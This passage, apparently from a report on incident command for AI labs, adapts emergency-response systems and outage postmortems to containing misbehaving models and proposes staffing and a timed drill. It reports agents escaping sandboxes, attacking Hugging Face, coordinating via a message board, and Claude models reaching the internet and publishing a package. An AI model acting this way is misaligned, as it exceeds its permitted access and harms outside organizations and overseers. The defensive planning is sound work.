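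In ICS, the first qualified person to arrive takes command until someone relieves them. At a lab, this would usually be whoever answers the page. Under this rule, one of the on-call staff on 27 June would have been in command and, instead of only advising, would have had to decide whether the test continued and write down why.

The head of the affected research project should not command the response, even though this person may know the model better than anyone. Stopping the model could make the project lose weeks of work and a great deal of computing time, so the head has a strong reason to hope that the alert is harmless. The project's own choices may also turn out to be part of the cause, as OpenAI's training rewards did, which is uncomfortable for anyone to discover about their own work. People who work with a model every day also get used to its oddities, so someone else should judge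 whether a strange action is routine, even though the project's staff may well be right that it is.

The best argument for putting the project head in charge is speed. An outsider may not know which of several hundred jobs to stop, or may ruin a valuable experiment over a false alarm. The lab can address this risk by making the project head, or a deputy, a specialist adviser who must respond when paged and reports to the investigation lead. Emergency medicine has a similar arrangement, in which a physician can command but is often more useful in another position.

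The head of security is a better choice than the project head, but security staff are used to looking for an intruder and closing the way in. In early July, that approach did not explain the agents' behaviour. A commander from security should therefore have a deputy from alignment, and vice versa. The deputy can question the commander's theory of what is happening and take over at a shift change.

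### A staffing example

Suppose a lab fills six roles around the clock: the commander and the leads for operations, investigation, evidence, planning and communications. With three eight-hour shifts, it needs 18 people a day. If the commander and the operations lead each have a deputy on every shift, it needs 24, and if every role has a deputy, it needs 36.

Eighteen people can't staff six roles around the clock for long, because none of them would get a day off. Each role has 21 shifts a week, for a total of 126. If everyone works five shifts a week, the lab needs at least 26 people who can fill any role, or 30 if each person is trained for only one. A large lab can find 30 people, especially if offices in different time zones let it avoid some of the night work. A small lab may have to combine planning with communications, or borrow responders from a security company.

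Even a fairly short incident can last longer than one shift. OpenAI's response to the alert of 19 July ran from midday until after midnight. With eight-hour shifts, at least one commander would have had to hand over before the company knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Suppose the response grows to 60 people, not counting its leaders. With at most five people per leader, they need 12 team leaders. That is too many for the commander to manage directly, so the response needs another layer in between. Operations could have five of the teams, investigation five and evidence two. The heads of those three sections, together with the planning and communications leads, give the commander five direct reports. The response then has 78 people on duty: 60 responders, 12 team leaders, five leads and one commander. Two layers of leaders can direct up to 125 responders, compared with 25 for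 a single layer.

Keeping all 78 on duty around the clock would take 234 people. Few labs could or should commit that many. Once operations has stopped the model, most of the investigators can go home and read transcripts in the morning. A large response also gives more people the details and more accounts access to the evidence, which is risky when an agent may have stolen credentials.

### What labs have published

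METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, from Anthropic and OpenAI to the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. These policies deal mostly with prevention, as Mengesha pointed out, and do not amount to a plan for responding when a model escapes.

OpenAI has published the most about its response, although most of what it describes is still planned. By August 2026 it had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is now adding a misalignment protocol with four elements. The first is a set of triggers, graded by severity, that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. These behaviours include attempts to get round boundaries and to defeat another company's security controls. The second is a procedure for handling alerts from automated monitoring or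 employees. The third specifies which teams must take part, and the fourth specifies who makes the major decisions, from pausing a model to approving its return.

The first two elements address the failure to pass on the May sighting of the message board. The last two overlap with much of the organization proposed here, but OpenAI's description of them does not mention putting one person in command, which could be a serious gap. If research decides on pausing, infrastructure on isolation and legal on notification, responders may need three approvals in the first hour, and the required teams can end up meeting with no one in charge. The protocol would work much better if one person had the authority to make all these decisions during an incident and could delegate it.

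Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's published arrangements cover senior oversight more than command. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes a Google DeepMind commitment that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council will review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Those thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, which usually leave time for the council to meet. In a misbehaviour incident, waiting for approval could cause the commander to lose hours, so the council should approve the plan beforehand. According to the same comparison, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

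Guidelight AI Standards, which grades labs on their safety practices, found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not mention limiting a model's deployment as a response to a misalignment incident. This is a strange omission, since restricting who can use a model is one of the simplest things a developer can do.

The criticism comes from an assessment that Guidelight published on its website in August 2026. Guidelight scored five labs from 0 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented) on six practices: logging, how well monitors work, restrictions on risky actions, automatic cut-offs, outside review and containment plans. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) compared news coverage of the assessment with Guidelight's table and found that reporters had confused two results. OpenAI's widely reported lead, with 3 out of 5, was only for containment plans,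 and it tied with Anthropic overall.

| Lab | Overall grade | Average score (0–5) | Implied total (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.50 | 15 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.50 | 15 |
| Google | D+ | 1.50 | 9 |
| xAI | D- | 0.83 | 5 |
| Meta | F | 0.67 | 4 |

The totals in the last column are correct only if Guidelight weighted the six practices equally, which fits the averages. If so, OpenAI scored 12 points combined on the five practices other than its containment plan. Anthropic must have scored more on those five, because it had the same total and a lower score for its containment plan.

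According to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, Anthropic and Meta scored lowest for containment plans, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan. OpenAI scored highest, with a 3, mostly because it had paused workloads and described the steps it took. That score is partly due to OpenAI having had a public incident to describe. It also came out a few days before OpenAI's technical report, so it can't reflect the four new elements.

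The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is similarly harsh. No company scored above C- for existential safety, and reviewers judged the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". The index does count Meta's provisions on loss of control among the constructive attempts. This is compatible with Guidelight's finding, since a company can have a policy on loss of control without publishing how its staff would respond.

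### Unpublished plans and absent ones

Guidelight looked only at public material, so a low score for containment means that a lab has published little, not that it has no plan. Several companies told Guidelight they had undisclosed measures, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others as building contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI. Even so, Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised by how little the companies had said about handling a serious escape.

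Labs have some legitimate reasons to keep quiet. ZURB attributes part of the silence to legal caution, citing a lawyer's warning about promises that are too specific. Security is another reason. Models learn from text on the internet and can often search it, so a published plan may reach the model it is meant to contain. A lab should therefore keep its out-of-band channels and the exact settings of its monitors secret. But this doesn't justify hiding the whole plan. Disclosing that the lab has an incident commander, that the project head can't be one, or that staff held a drill in October would help a model very little.

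An undisclosed plan may also be out of date or unknown to the people on call. OpenAI had a response plan by August but still found it needed to clarify who makes the main decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished plan is good or neglected.

Digital Matters contrasts the labs with hosting and payment companies, which must meet incident response requirements with fixed deadlines and annual tests. Those companies don't generally publish their response plans either, but they show them to auditors and customers under confidentiality agreements. Labs could do the same, and four of them have already let METR see non-public information about their internal use of AI. An auditor could read the full plan, check the date of the last drill, ask who would be in command that night, and phone that person to confirm that they know they have that role.

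## Where incident command has failed, and what drills must test

In July 2001, two months before the September 11 attacks, New York City Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive that named one agency as incident commander for each type of emergency, to prevent conflict between agencies with overlapping duties. But the fire and police departments each still considered themselves operationally autonomous, according to *Heroism and Horror*, the chapter on the emergency response in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report.

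A lab's staff could easily ignore a sensible plan under pressure too. The best protection is practice, and past failures of ICS show what a lab most needs to practise.

### Two responses on one morning

The first plane hit the World Trade Center's North Tower at 8:46, and 102 minutes later both towers had collapsed. By 8:57, fire chiefs in the North Tower's lobby had ordered the evacuation of both towers. Nobody told the police department's 911 operators or the fire department's own dispatchers about the order, and for the next hour many of them kept advising callers to stay where they were.

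On September 11, 2001, New York's police and fire departments ran separate command posts. At 9:51 a police helicopter pilot warned that large pieces of the South Tower seemed about to fall, but fire chiefs later told the 9/11 Commission that they had lacked information from the police pilots. When the tower fell at 9:59, the crew of a fire department boat immediately reported it by radio. Breakdowns within the fire department, whose main command post had stopped working, kept that report from the chiefs on the scene.

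The city's Office of Emergency Management was supposed to coordinate the agencies, but even before its staff evacuated, it was not getting them to share information. Its headquarters was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, in the complex under attack, and it had no backup site. A lab makes the same mistake if it runs its emergency channel on servers that the suspected agents can reach.

The 9/11 Commission found that poor coordination did not harm the evacuation of civilians, and it declined to estimate whether better coordination would have saved responders' lives. It also rejected a popular belief that police pilots had predicted the first collapse.

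At the Pentagon, responders established command at 9:41, minutes after a plane hit the building. At 9:55 the commander ordered everyone out of the impact area because part of the building was about to collapse. That part collapsed two minutes later and injured no responders. Many of the fire and police agencies there had worked together at regional events and in training exercises.

Even so, the commander had to deal with people outside the response. In an account published by FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, the commander recalls that military staff kept trying to re-enter the building to look for colleagues. The commander ordered a cordon to keep them out, and military leaders accepted it and told their staff to stand down.

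The Pentagon was also a much easier job, so joint training shouldn't get credit for the whole difference between the two responses. Responders had a single low building to deal with, and they could close off the site. They still had trouble with overloaded radios and units that turned up uninvited. The comparison suggests that training together helps, but it doesn't show how much.

### What researchers have found

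Most research on ICS consists of case studies, interviews and surveys, and its conclusions depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters in which federal urban search and rescue teams took part. They called ICS a partial solution that worked best when its users already belonged to a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged during the response. They thought the federal government's attempt to manage every kind of disaster through ICS would probably not work as intended. Federal rescue teams go mainly to large disasters, so this sample leaves out the ordinary fires and crashes for which responders use ICS most often.

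Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied those ordinary emergencies through interviews and observation in one fire department, and reached a much more favourable view in their 2001 paper. They found that officers could add or drop roles as a fire changed, move people between them, and let someone with the right expertise make decisions normally reserved for a higher rank. Firefighters could also improvise within limits, and they took care to maintain a shared understanding of what the fire was doing.

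A lab should let authority shift in the same way. An alignment researcher who understands a strange transcript might direct several security engineers for an hour, while the commander keeps overall control. But Bigley and Roberts studied firefighters who worked together every week, and a lab's responders may never have met.

Donald Moynihan's 2009 case studies of ICS in several crises fall between these two views. ICS looks like a strict hierarchy, but the people in it usually still work for separate organizations. They share authority and sometimes fight over it, and they need trust where orders aren't enough. Moynihan's earlier report for the IBM Center for the Business of Government, *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, calls ICS a "hierarchical network" and credits it with remarkable success when responders use it appropriately.

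Jensen and Thompson reviewed the body of research on ICS, described it as scant but growing, and concluded that the system may have limited usefulness. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, attributes much of the disagreement over ICS to the size of the emergencies studied, since critics tend to look at catastrophes and defenders at everyday operations. Chang, a former fire officer, also warns readers of a possible personal bias towards the hierarchical side of ICS.

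A lab's situation resembles both kinds of emergency. Its responders work for one company, as firefighters work for one department, but the problem they face is not routine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may be the closest precedent. According to the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, the agency tried the standard federal version of ICS, then revised it heavily because it has to produce authoritative knowledge during a crisis. Unlike a fire commander, who can usually see the fire, a lab has to discover what it is dealing with while it tries to stop it, as the CDC does with a new disease. The CDC is only one case, but its experience supports making investigation a central part of the response from the start.

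### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. ICS was already the national standard. A fire chief who worked on the response recalled that you couldn't go two blocks in New Orleans without running into somebody's command post, but nobody was coordinating them. Everyone assumed the posts would eventually join into a larger structure but didn't know how to make that happen.

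The chief was one of eleven experienced incident managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy for *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006). The paper also quotes the White House review of the disaster, which found that federal command centres had unclear and overlapping roles. Federal staff sent to the field often lacked a working knowledge of the national system, or even a basic understanding of ICS. Officials tried to make up for this by training people on the spot, but according to research that Chang cites, this training did not seem to help people new to the system.

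The organizations had formally adopted ICS but hadn't used it enough to become good at it. This is common even when there is no major emergency. Chang describes a 2011 survey of 728 organizations in Ohio, where most respondents trained in ICS thought the basic training was useful for everyone. But nearly all respondents from public works departments said they seldom or never used ICS in their daily work.

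Responders at AI labs are at particular risk of getting out of practice, because serious misbehaviour incidents are still rare enough that a responder might go a year without one. A lab can give them more practice by using the same roles and log for ordinary outages and minor security alerts. Responders will then only have to learn what is different when a model misbehaves.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

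On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The well leaked oil until 15 July. American law requires the company responsible for a spill to pay for the cleanup and help carry it out under federal direction. The Coast Guard therefore led a unified command in which BP's representatives worked alongside federal and state officials. Including BP made sense because the well was about a mile under water, and only the oil industry had the equipment and engineers to close it.

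BP's role made many people distrust the response, and the size of the leak became the main point of dispute. BP faced fines for every barrel spilled, so it had a financial reason to prefer a low figure. The official estimate started at 1,000 barrels a day, rose to 5,000 on 28 April and stayed there for about a month. Government scientists eventually put the initial flow at about 62,000. A government scientist had produced the 5,000 figure, so the error was not BP's alone, but in November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress by giving it misleading information about the flow.

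Local leaders also disputed who should be in charge. State and local governments lead the response to a hurricane, with federal support, but the federal government leads the response to a large oil spill. The heads of Louisiana's parishes (counties) were used to the hurricane arrangement and resented federal control. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that commanders sometimes placed boom, the floating barriers that hold back oil, to satisfy politicians instead of putting it where it would do the most good. The Coast Guard eventually assigned an officer to each parish president.

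A lab whose model attacks another company will be in a similar position to BP. Nobody else will know the model as well or be able to stop every copy inside the lab, so governments and victims will have to rely on the lab's staff. The lab will also have reason to undercount victims, since each one may sue. In July 2026 the public could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, but a victim with weaker security might have been unable to produce one. The lab therefore needs to practise giving its records to an outsider who can check its figures during the incident, while the lab keeps control of its systems.

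### Poor system or poor practice

Defenders of ICS reply that these failures come from using it badly. New York's agencies did not follow their own directive, and the federal staff at Katrina had not learned the system. Neighbouring Mississippi used unified command successfully in the same hurricane, according to *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi*. State and federal officials there made decisions jointly at every level. The article lists what members of a unified command need: authority, a shared location, equal standing and a common understanding of the situation.

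The managers who spoke to Donahue and Tuohy also mostly blamed practice. They said agencies trained separately, learned different versions of ICS and did not trust each other. The people agencies sent to coordination centres often had no authority to decide anything. A lab will have the same problem if its legal or research department sends someone to the emergency call who has to check every answer with a manager.

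This defence is persuasive for any single disaster but less so for all of them together. Reviewers found no single person in charge after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the command post for the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 had three locations within a few hours. Similar problems followed in New York and New Orleans. If responders keep using a system badly after decades of reports on how to improve, the system may be too hard for them to use well. Defenders can also blame any failure on poor practice, which makes their claim hard to test.

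Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, surveyed responders in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, comparing members of standing incident teams with people who had come together for a particular emergency. The team members had significantly more ICS training, but they did not rate their last big response as more successful or more effective. After Bailey removed the weaker factors, only trust in people outside the responder's own team was still linked to both ratings. These are people's opinions of their own work, and a response that went well may itself increase trust. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more courses would solve the problem.

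A lab's chief executive can order every department to use the same system, while a mayor cannot order the federal government to do so. A lab therefore has much less excuse than a city for poor practice. It can put people from security, research and infrastructure through the same drills, so that they know each other before an incident starts. It can also prevent parallel commands from forming within the company.

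Distrust from outside and problems that no routine covers are harder to fix. Internal training won't persuade a breached company that the lab is counting honestly. Responders can't learn a procedure for behaviour nobody has seen before, but they can practise deciding who will investigate it and what should stop in the meantime.

### What existing exercises have found

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025, in which participants talked through a fast-moving loss of control at a frontier lab without touching real systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the exercises, held a year before the attack on Hugging Face, showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what current and near-future models can do. To act on that warning, a lab needs more specific findings from its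 own exercises, such as how many minutes it takes to find and stop every copy of a model.

Google has practised for outages in two ways. Many of its teams play a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer describes an outage, often a real one, and another explains what they would check and do. The game is easy enough to play every week. Since 2006 Google has also run a company-wide programme called Disaster Recovery Testing, in which staff respond to invented disasters and sometimes switch off real systems.

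Google's company-wide tests exposed failures that a conversation would probably have missed. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, wrote in 2012 that only one person found the right emergency conference call in the first drill of Google's communications plan. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. In a later drill, someone put the call on hold, and the hold music played to everyone on the line. A lab that has written down an out-of-band channel but never tested it with many people on it should expect similar problems.

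Real incidents are also good material for drills. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, leading to unauthorized access at three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In one case, a model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July. A drill should therefore make responders search old runs as well as watch current ones.

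### A two-hour scenario

The scenario below and all its figures are invented for illustration. It starts from three conditions that IST found in the incidents of summer 2026: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A new checkpoint is taking a hacking test with 400 agents in a misconfigured sandbox. Ten people from that week's on-call rota fill the command roles. Three facilitators play everyone else and deliver the injects, which are news the players must react to.

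Responders should carry out part of the drill on real systems. In a meeting, someone can say in seconds that operations will stop the runs, but OpenAI's responders took more than five hours on 19 July to begin stopping them. The facilitators start 400 harmless jobs on spare machines in two computing clusters, and operations has to stop them. The facilitators also plant an alert about the same test in the incident records, dated a month earlier and marked as resolved. The planning lead passes by finding it within the first hour.

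| Minute | Inject | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert reports that an agent in the test has contacted an outside address. | By minute 10, one person has taken command and the log shows who and when. |
| 10 | Facilitators announce that agents may be able to read the company's main chat service. | By minute 20, all ten players are on the out-of-band channel. Nobody discusses containment on the old one. |
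| 20 | The head of the project says the alert is harmless and that stopping would waste three weeks of work. | By minute 30, the commander has ordered a stop or logged evidence that clears the alert. |
| 40 | The job scheduler shows no jobs running, but machines in the second cluster are still sending traffic. | The investigation lead notices before the commander tells anyone that the model is contained. All 400 jobs have stopped by minute 60. |
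| 50 | A security director who has not heard about the response opens a second call and starts giving orders. | By minute 60, the second call has closed and the people on it report to the commander. |
| 60 | A hosting company asks customer support about a break-in by unidentified agents. | By minute 75, the question has reached the commander, and a liaison officer has asked for details to compare with the lab's records. |
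| 75 | Facilitators remove the commander without warning. | By minute 80, the deputy has taken over using the log alone, and everyone knows it. |
| 85 | The chief executive wants to know how many outside systems the agents reached. Transcripts show 3, but network records suggest about 30. | The lab reports both figures with their sources and gives the records to an outside reviewer. |
| 100 | An investigator finds text written by the agents in data that is being used to train another model. No procedure covers this. | By minute 110, the commander has paused that training or logged a reason not to, and one named person is finding out how much text is involved. |
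| 115 | Facilitators ask each player separately who is in command, what the current objective is and what the player may do without asking. | Everyone names the right commander, and at most one player gets another answer wrong. |

The questions at minute 115 take only a few minutes and may be the most useful part of the drill. At the World Trade Center, fire chiefs were evacuating the towers while dispatchers told callers to stay where they were. Most of those dispatchers were probably following their instructions. A commander who sees only that everyone is busy can easily miss that teams are working from conflicting instructions.

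A drill also needs clear passing standards, which the facilitators should write down beforehand so that a sympathetic audience doesn't lower them afterwards. In this scenario, a team should fail the whole drill if it hasn't stopped the test by minute 30 and has no evidence that clears the alert, or if it announces containment while jobs are still running. On the other standards, the lab might require eight passes out of ten. If every team passes at the first attempt, the scenario is probably too easy.

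### Keeping drills useful

If the rota has 30 people and ten take part in each monthly drill, everyone would do about four drills a year. The lab should change the mix each time, because fixed teams would get to know only each other. At least one drill a year should start with a real, unannounced page at night. Another should include the cloud company that hosts the lab's models, so that both sides learn who can switch off what before a real incident.

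After each drill, the lab should assign every failure an owner and repeat the failed part within a month. Donahue and Tuohy found that emergency services identify lessons fairly easily but often fail to make lasting changes, so the same problems return. A long report recommending better communication is unlikely to change much, whereas trying again to get ten people onto the emergency channel will show whether the lab has improved.

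The lab should keep its drill scenarios and results out of its models' training data and out of running agents' reach, because these records describe where the lab's response is slow.

The weakness of drills is that somebody has to imagine the emergency first. Few people writing a scenario in early 2026 would have thought of hundreds of agents organizing through a software store. To reduce this problem, the lab can have outsiders write some of the scenarios, especially people who have studied how models misbehave, and keep the details from all participants.

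## What postmortems of large computer outages show about response

Real outages can involve failures that nobody imagined when planning a drill. Companies often publish a postmortem afterward, a written account of what happened and how staff responded. The best ones give clock times for five moments: when the harm began, when staff noticed it, when they correctly identified the cause, when they stopped most of the harm (mitigation), and when everything worked again (recovery). The outages at Knight Capital, GitLab, Facebook, Google Cloud and Cloudflare are among the best documented, and each response ran into trouble at a different point.

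### Looking for the fault while the damage grows

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy a new version of its software to one of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Old code on that server no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting at 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, according to the order that settled the US stock market regulator's case against the company (SEC, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013). Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading automatically when the account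 passed that limit.

Knight stayed connected to the market while its technology team looked for the fault. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began making the same error as the eighth. Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then it had made 4 million trades, and its eventual loss averaged over $10 million a minute.

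Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing why it was malfunctioning. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting it, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this system.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also spent a long time on the wrong explanation. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots, and the larger file crashed the software that handles traffic. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first some versions were good, so its network kept recovering and failing again. An internal fault rarely behaves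 like that, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

Staff first tried to repair a storage service that was showing symptoms. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software, although they were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30.

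Reversing the 11:05 change early on would probably have stopped the bad files, even before anyone understood the connection. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess in an outage, but at Knight it made things worse. Disconnecting Knight's system would have worked whatever the cause. A lab's first response to a misbehaving model should also work without a diagnosis. Stopping every run of the model does, whereas blocking the route the agents seem to have used works only if responders have identified it correctly and found any others.

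A precaution can cause an outage. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed its configuration to protect against a newly discovered vulnerability.

### Tools that fail with the system

On 4 October 2021 a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet, as designed, because they could no longer reach the data centres.

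The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers would normally have used to investigate. Facebook's out-of-band network for emergencies was down too (Facebook, 2021). The company had to send engineers to the data centres, which it had deliberately made hard to enter. The equipment there is hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause and reconnect the network only once they were on site. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, relaying New York Times interviews, adds that some employees' badges no longer opened the doors. Facebook's account mentions the security procedures but not the badges.

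Facebook published no clock times for the outage, so the timings come from outsiders. Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, based on observations from Cloudflare's network, puts the start at about 15:40 UTC. It reports that Facebook's network became active again at about 21:00 and that its web address worked again at 21:20. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* puts the length of the outage at more than seven hours.

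Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. A lab faces a similar trade-off, because the controls that keep agents away from weights and servers can also delay the people trying to stop those agents. The lab can keep the controls and still decide beforehand who may enter each data centre in an emergency, and check that their keys work when the company network is down.

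Milder versions of the same problem are common. A Google outage also took down the status page meant to report it. During a Cloudflare outage, most customers could not log in to their control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare's debugging software also used so much processing power that it slowed the network further. GitLab did better in 2017, publishing news of its outage from a separate private copy of its software.

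Facebook's experience shows that a channel a lab believes is out-of-band may still depend on the systems that fail. The lab needs to trace what the channel depends on, including the login system, the address directory and the network it runs on. When the threat is a misbehaving model, the lab also needs to check whether agents hold credentials for any of these.

### Switches and backups

The best example of a prepared off switch comes from Google's outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. Two weeks before the outage, Google had installed new code in the system that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. The code could not handle blank fields, but it came with a "red button" to turn it off. A policy change with blank fields entered the system at about 10:45 Pacific time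 and spread worldwide within seconds, and the checking software began to crash everywhere.

Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes, and they finished rolling it out within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

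Even though a very experienced team responded quickly, it took about half an hour after they knew the cause for the switch to take effect everywhere. At the rate Hugging Face recorded in July 2026, agents would have taken about 80 more actions in that time. The switch also turned off only one feature, so engineers had to find out which feature was failing before they could use it. A switch that stops every run of a given model requires much less diagnosis. A lab should measure how long its switch takes, from the order to the last run stopping.

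GitLab, which hosts software projects, had no working backup when it needed one. On the night of 31 January 2017, an engineer was trying to repair the standby copy of its main database. GitLab (2017) wrote the next day that the engineer had planned to stop at around 23:00 local time but stayed on because of new problems. At about 23:27 UTC, the engineer deleted the data on the wrong server, the one holding the live database. By the time the engineer noticed, a second or two later, only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left.

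GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the backups didn't help. The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software. The system sent emails about these failures, but the mail server rejected them. Staff had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other methods were enough. They had also wiped the standby copy as part of the repair. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for unrelated work. Copying it from slow disks took around 18 hours, and GitLab still lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects.

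GitLab found that nobody had tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them, so it decided to assign an owner. A lab's off switch can also stop working without anyone noticing, because staff don't use it on a normal day. It needs a named owner and regular tests on real jobs.

An incident commander can notice more easily than a tired engineer that the engineer should go home. The commander can also insist that a second person read any destructive command before anyone runs it.

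### How long diagnosis and mitigation took

The table uses each company's reported time zone, with the time since onset in brackets. Facebook's times are outside measurements.

| Outage | Onset | Detection | Correct diagnosis | Mitigation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 (New York) | 9:30 | At the open | Not published | About 10:15 (45 min) | Orders stopped about 10:15; losses permanent |
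| GitLab, 2017 (UTC) | About 23:27 | Within seconds | Within seconds | 23:27, deletion stopped with most data gone | 18:14 next day (18 h 47 min) |
| Facebook, 2021 (UTC) | About 15:40 | Not published | Not published; confirmed on site | About 21:00 (5 h 20 min) | After 22:40 (over 7 h) |
| Google Cloud, 2025 (Pacific) | About 10:45 | By 10:47 (2 min) | By 10:55 (10 min) | By 11:25 (40 min) | Up to 13:25 in the slowest region (2 h 40 min) |
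| Cloudflare, 2025 (UTC) | 11:20 | 11:31 (11 min) | 13:37 (2 h 17 min) | Partial 13:05 (1 h 45 min); main 14:30 (3 h 10 min) | 17:06 (5 h 46 min) |

Cloudflare spent about 70% of the time before its main fix finding the cause, so faster diagnosis would have helped it a great deal. Google spent only a quarter of the time before its main fix on diagnosis. GitLab found the cause in seconds but its site was still down for most of a day, so faster diagnosis would not have helped. Facebook's engineers seem to have lost most of their time getting to the equipment, and Knight could have cut its losses without knowing the cause.

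Knight is also the closest match to a lab with a misbehaving model. Its harm came from what its system was doing, and would have ended soon after the system stopped. Stopping an agent that is attacking another company would also soon end the harm, except for harm from anything the agent had already copied out. The other four companies could not respond this way, because their harm came from a service that had stopped. A lab can therefore start by stopping the model, which is a simpler first move than most outage responders have. The choice is harder if customers depend on the same model, because pausing it would cause an outage.

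### Larger studies of incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, reports that engineers often work on mitigation and diagnosis at the same time. Among the serious incidents it examined in depth, bugs in code caused 21.5%, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers under time pressure preferred quick steps such as rolling back to an earlier version. The standard description of incident management puts diagnosis before mitigation. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), for example, lists four stages (detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation) and has engineers choose a fix based on the cause they have identified.

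These figures support separating the immediate fix from the permanent one. They don't show how often engineers acted before they knew the cause, since an engineer can understand a bug and still choose to roll back.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI services with Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Engineers took about 72% longer to mitigate AI incidents, partly because they often had to pass them between teams. Nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other purposes.

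The incidents in this study were mostly slow responses, failed deployments and bad answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often labs will miss a model acting against them. But labs are also monitoring new systems with new tools, and they should expect employees to spot some incidents first, as an OpenAI team did with the message board in May 2026.

The largest public collection of incident reports is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). ITOps Times reported that by 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organizations, and it has since grown to more than 10,000. Its researchers are best known for criticizing the mean time to resolve an incident (MTTR), a popular measure. Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the long ones largely determine the average. Verica also found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity.

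The five outages above illustrate both problems. They lasted seven hours on average, counting Knight's as 45 minutes and Facebook's as seven hours. Excluding GitLab's lowers the average to about four hours, even though the other companies' response times are unchanged. Knight's outage was by far the shortest, but it left the firm with serious capital problems.

A lab may have only two or three serious misbehaviour incidents a year, which makes an average even less informative. It would learn more by recording, for each incident, the time from alert to pause and whether monitoring or a person detected it first. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* still includes the average, but GitLab also aims to detect more than 80% of its serious incidents through automated alerts before any customer reports them.

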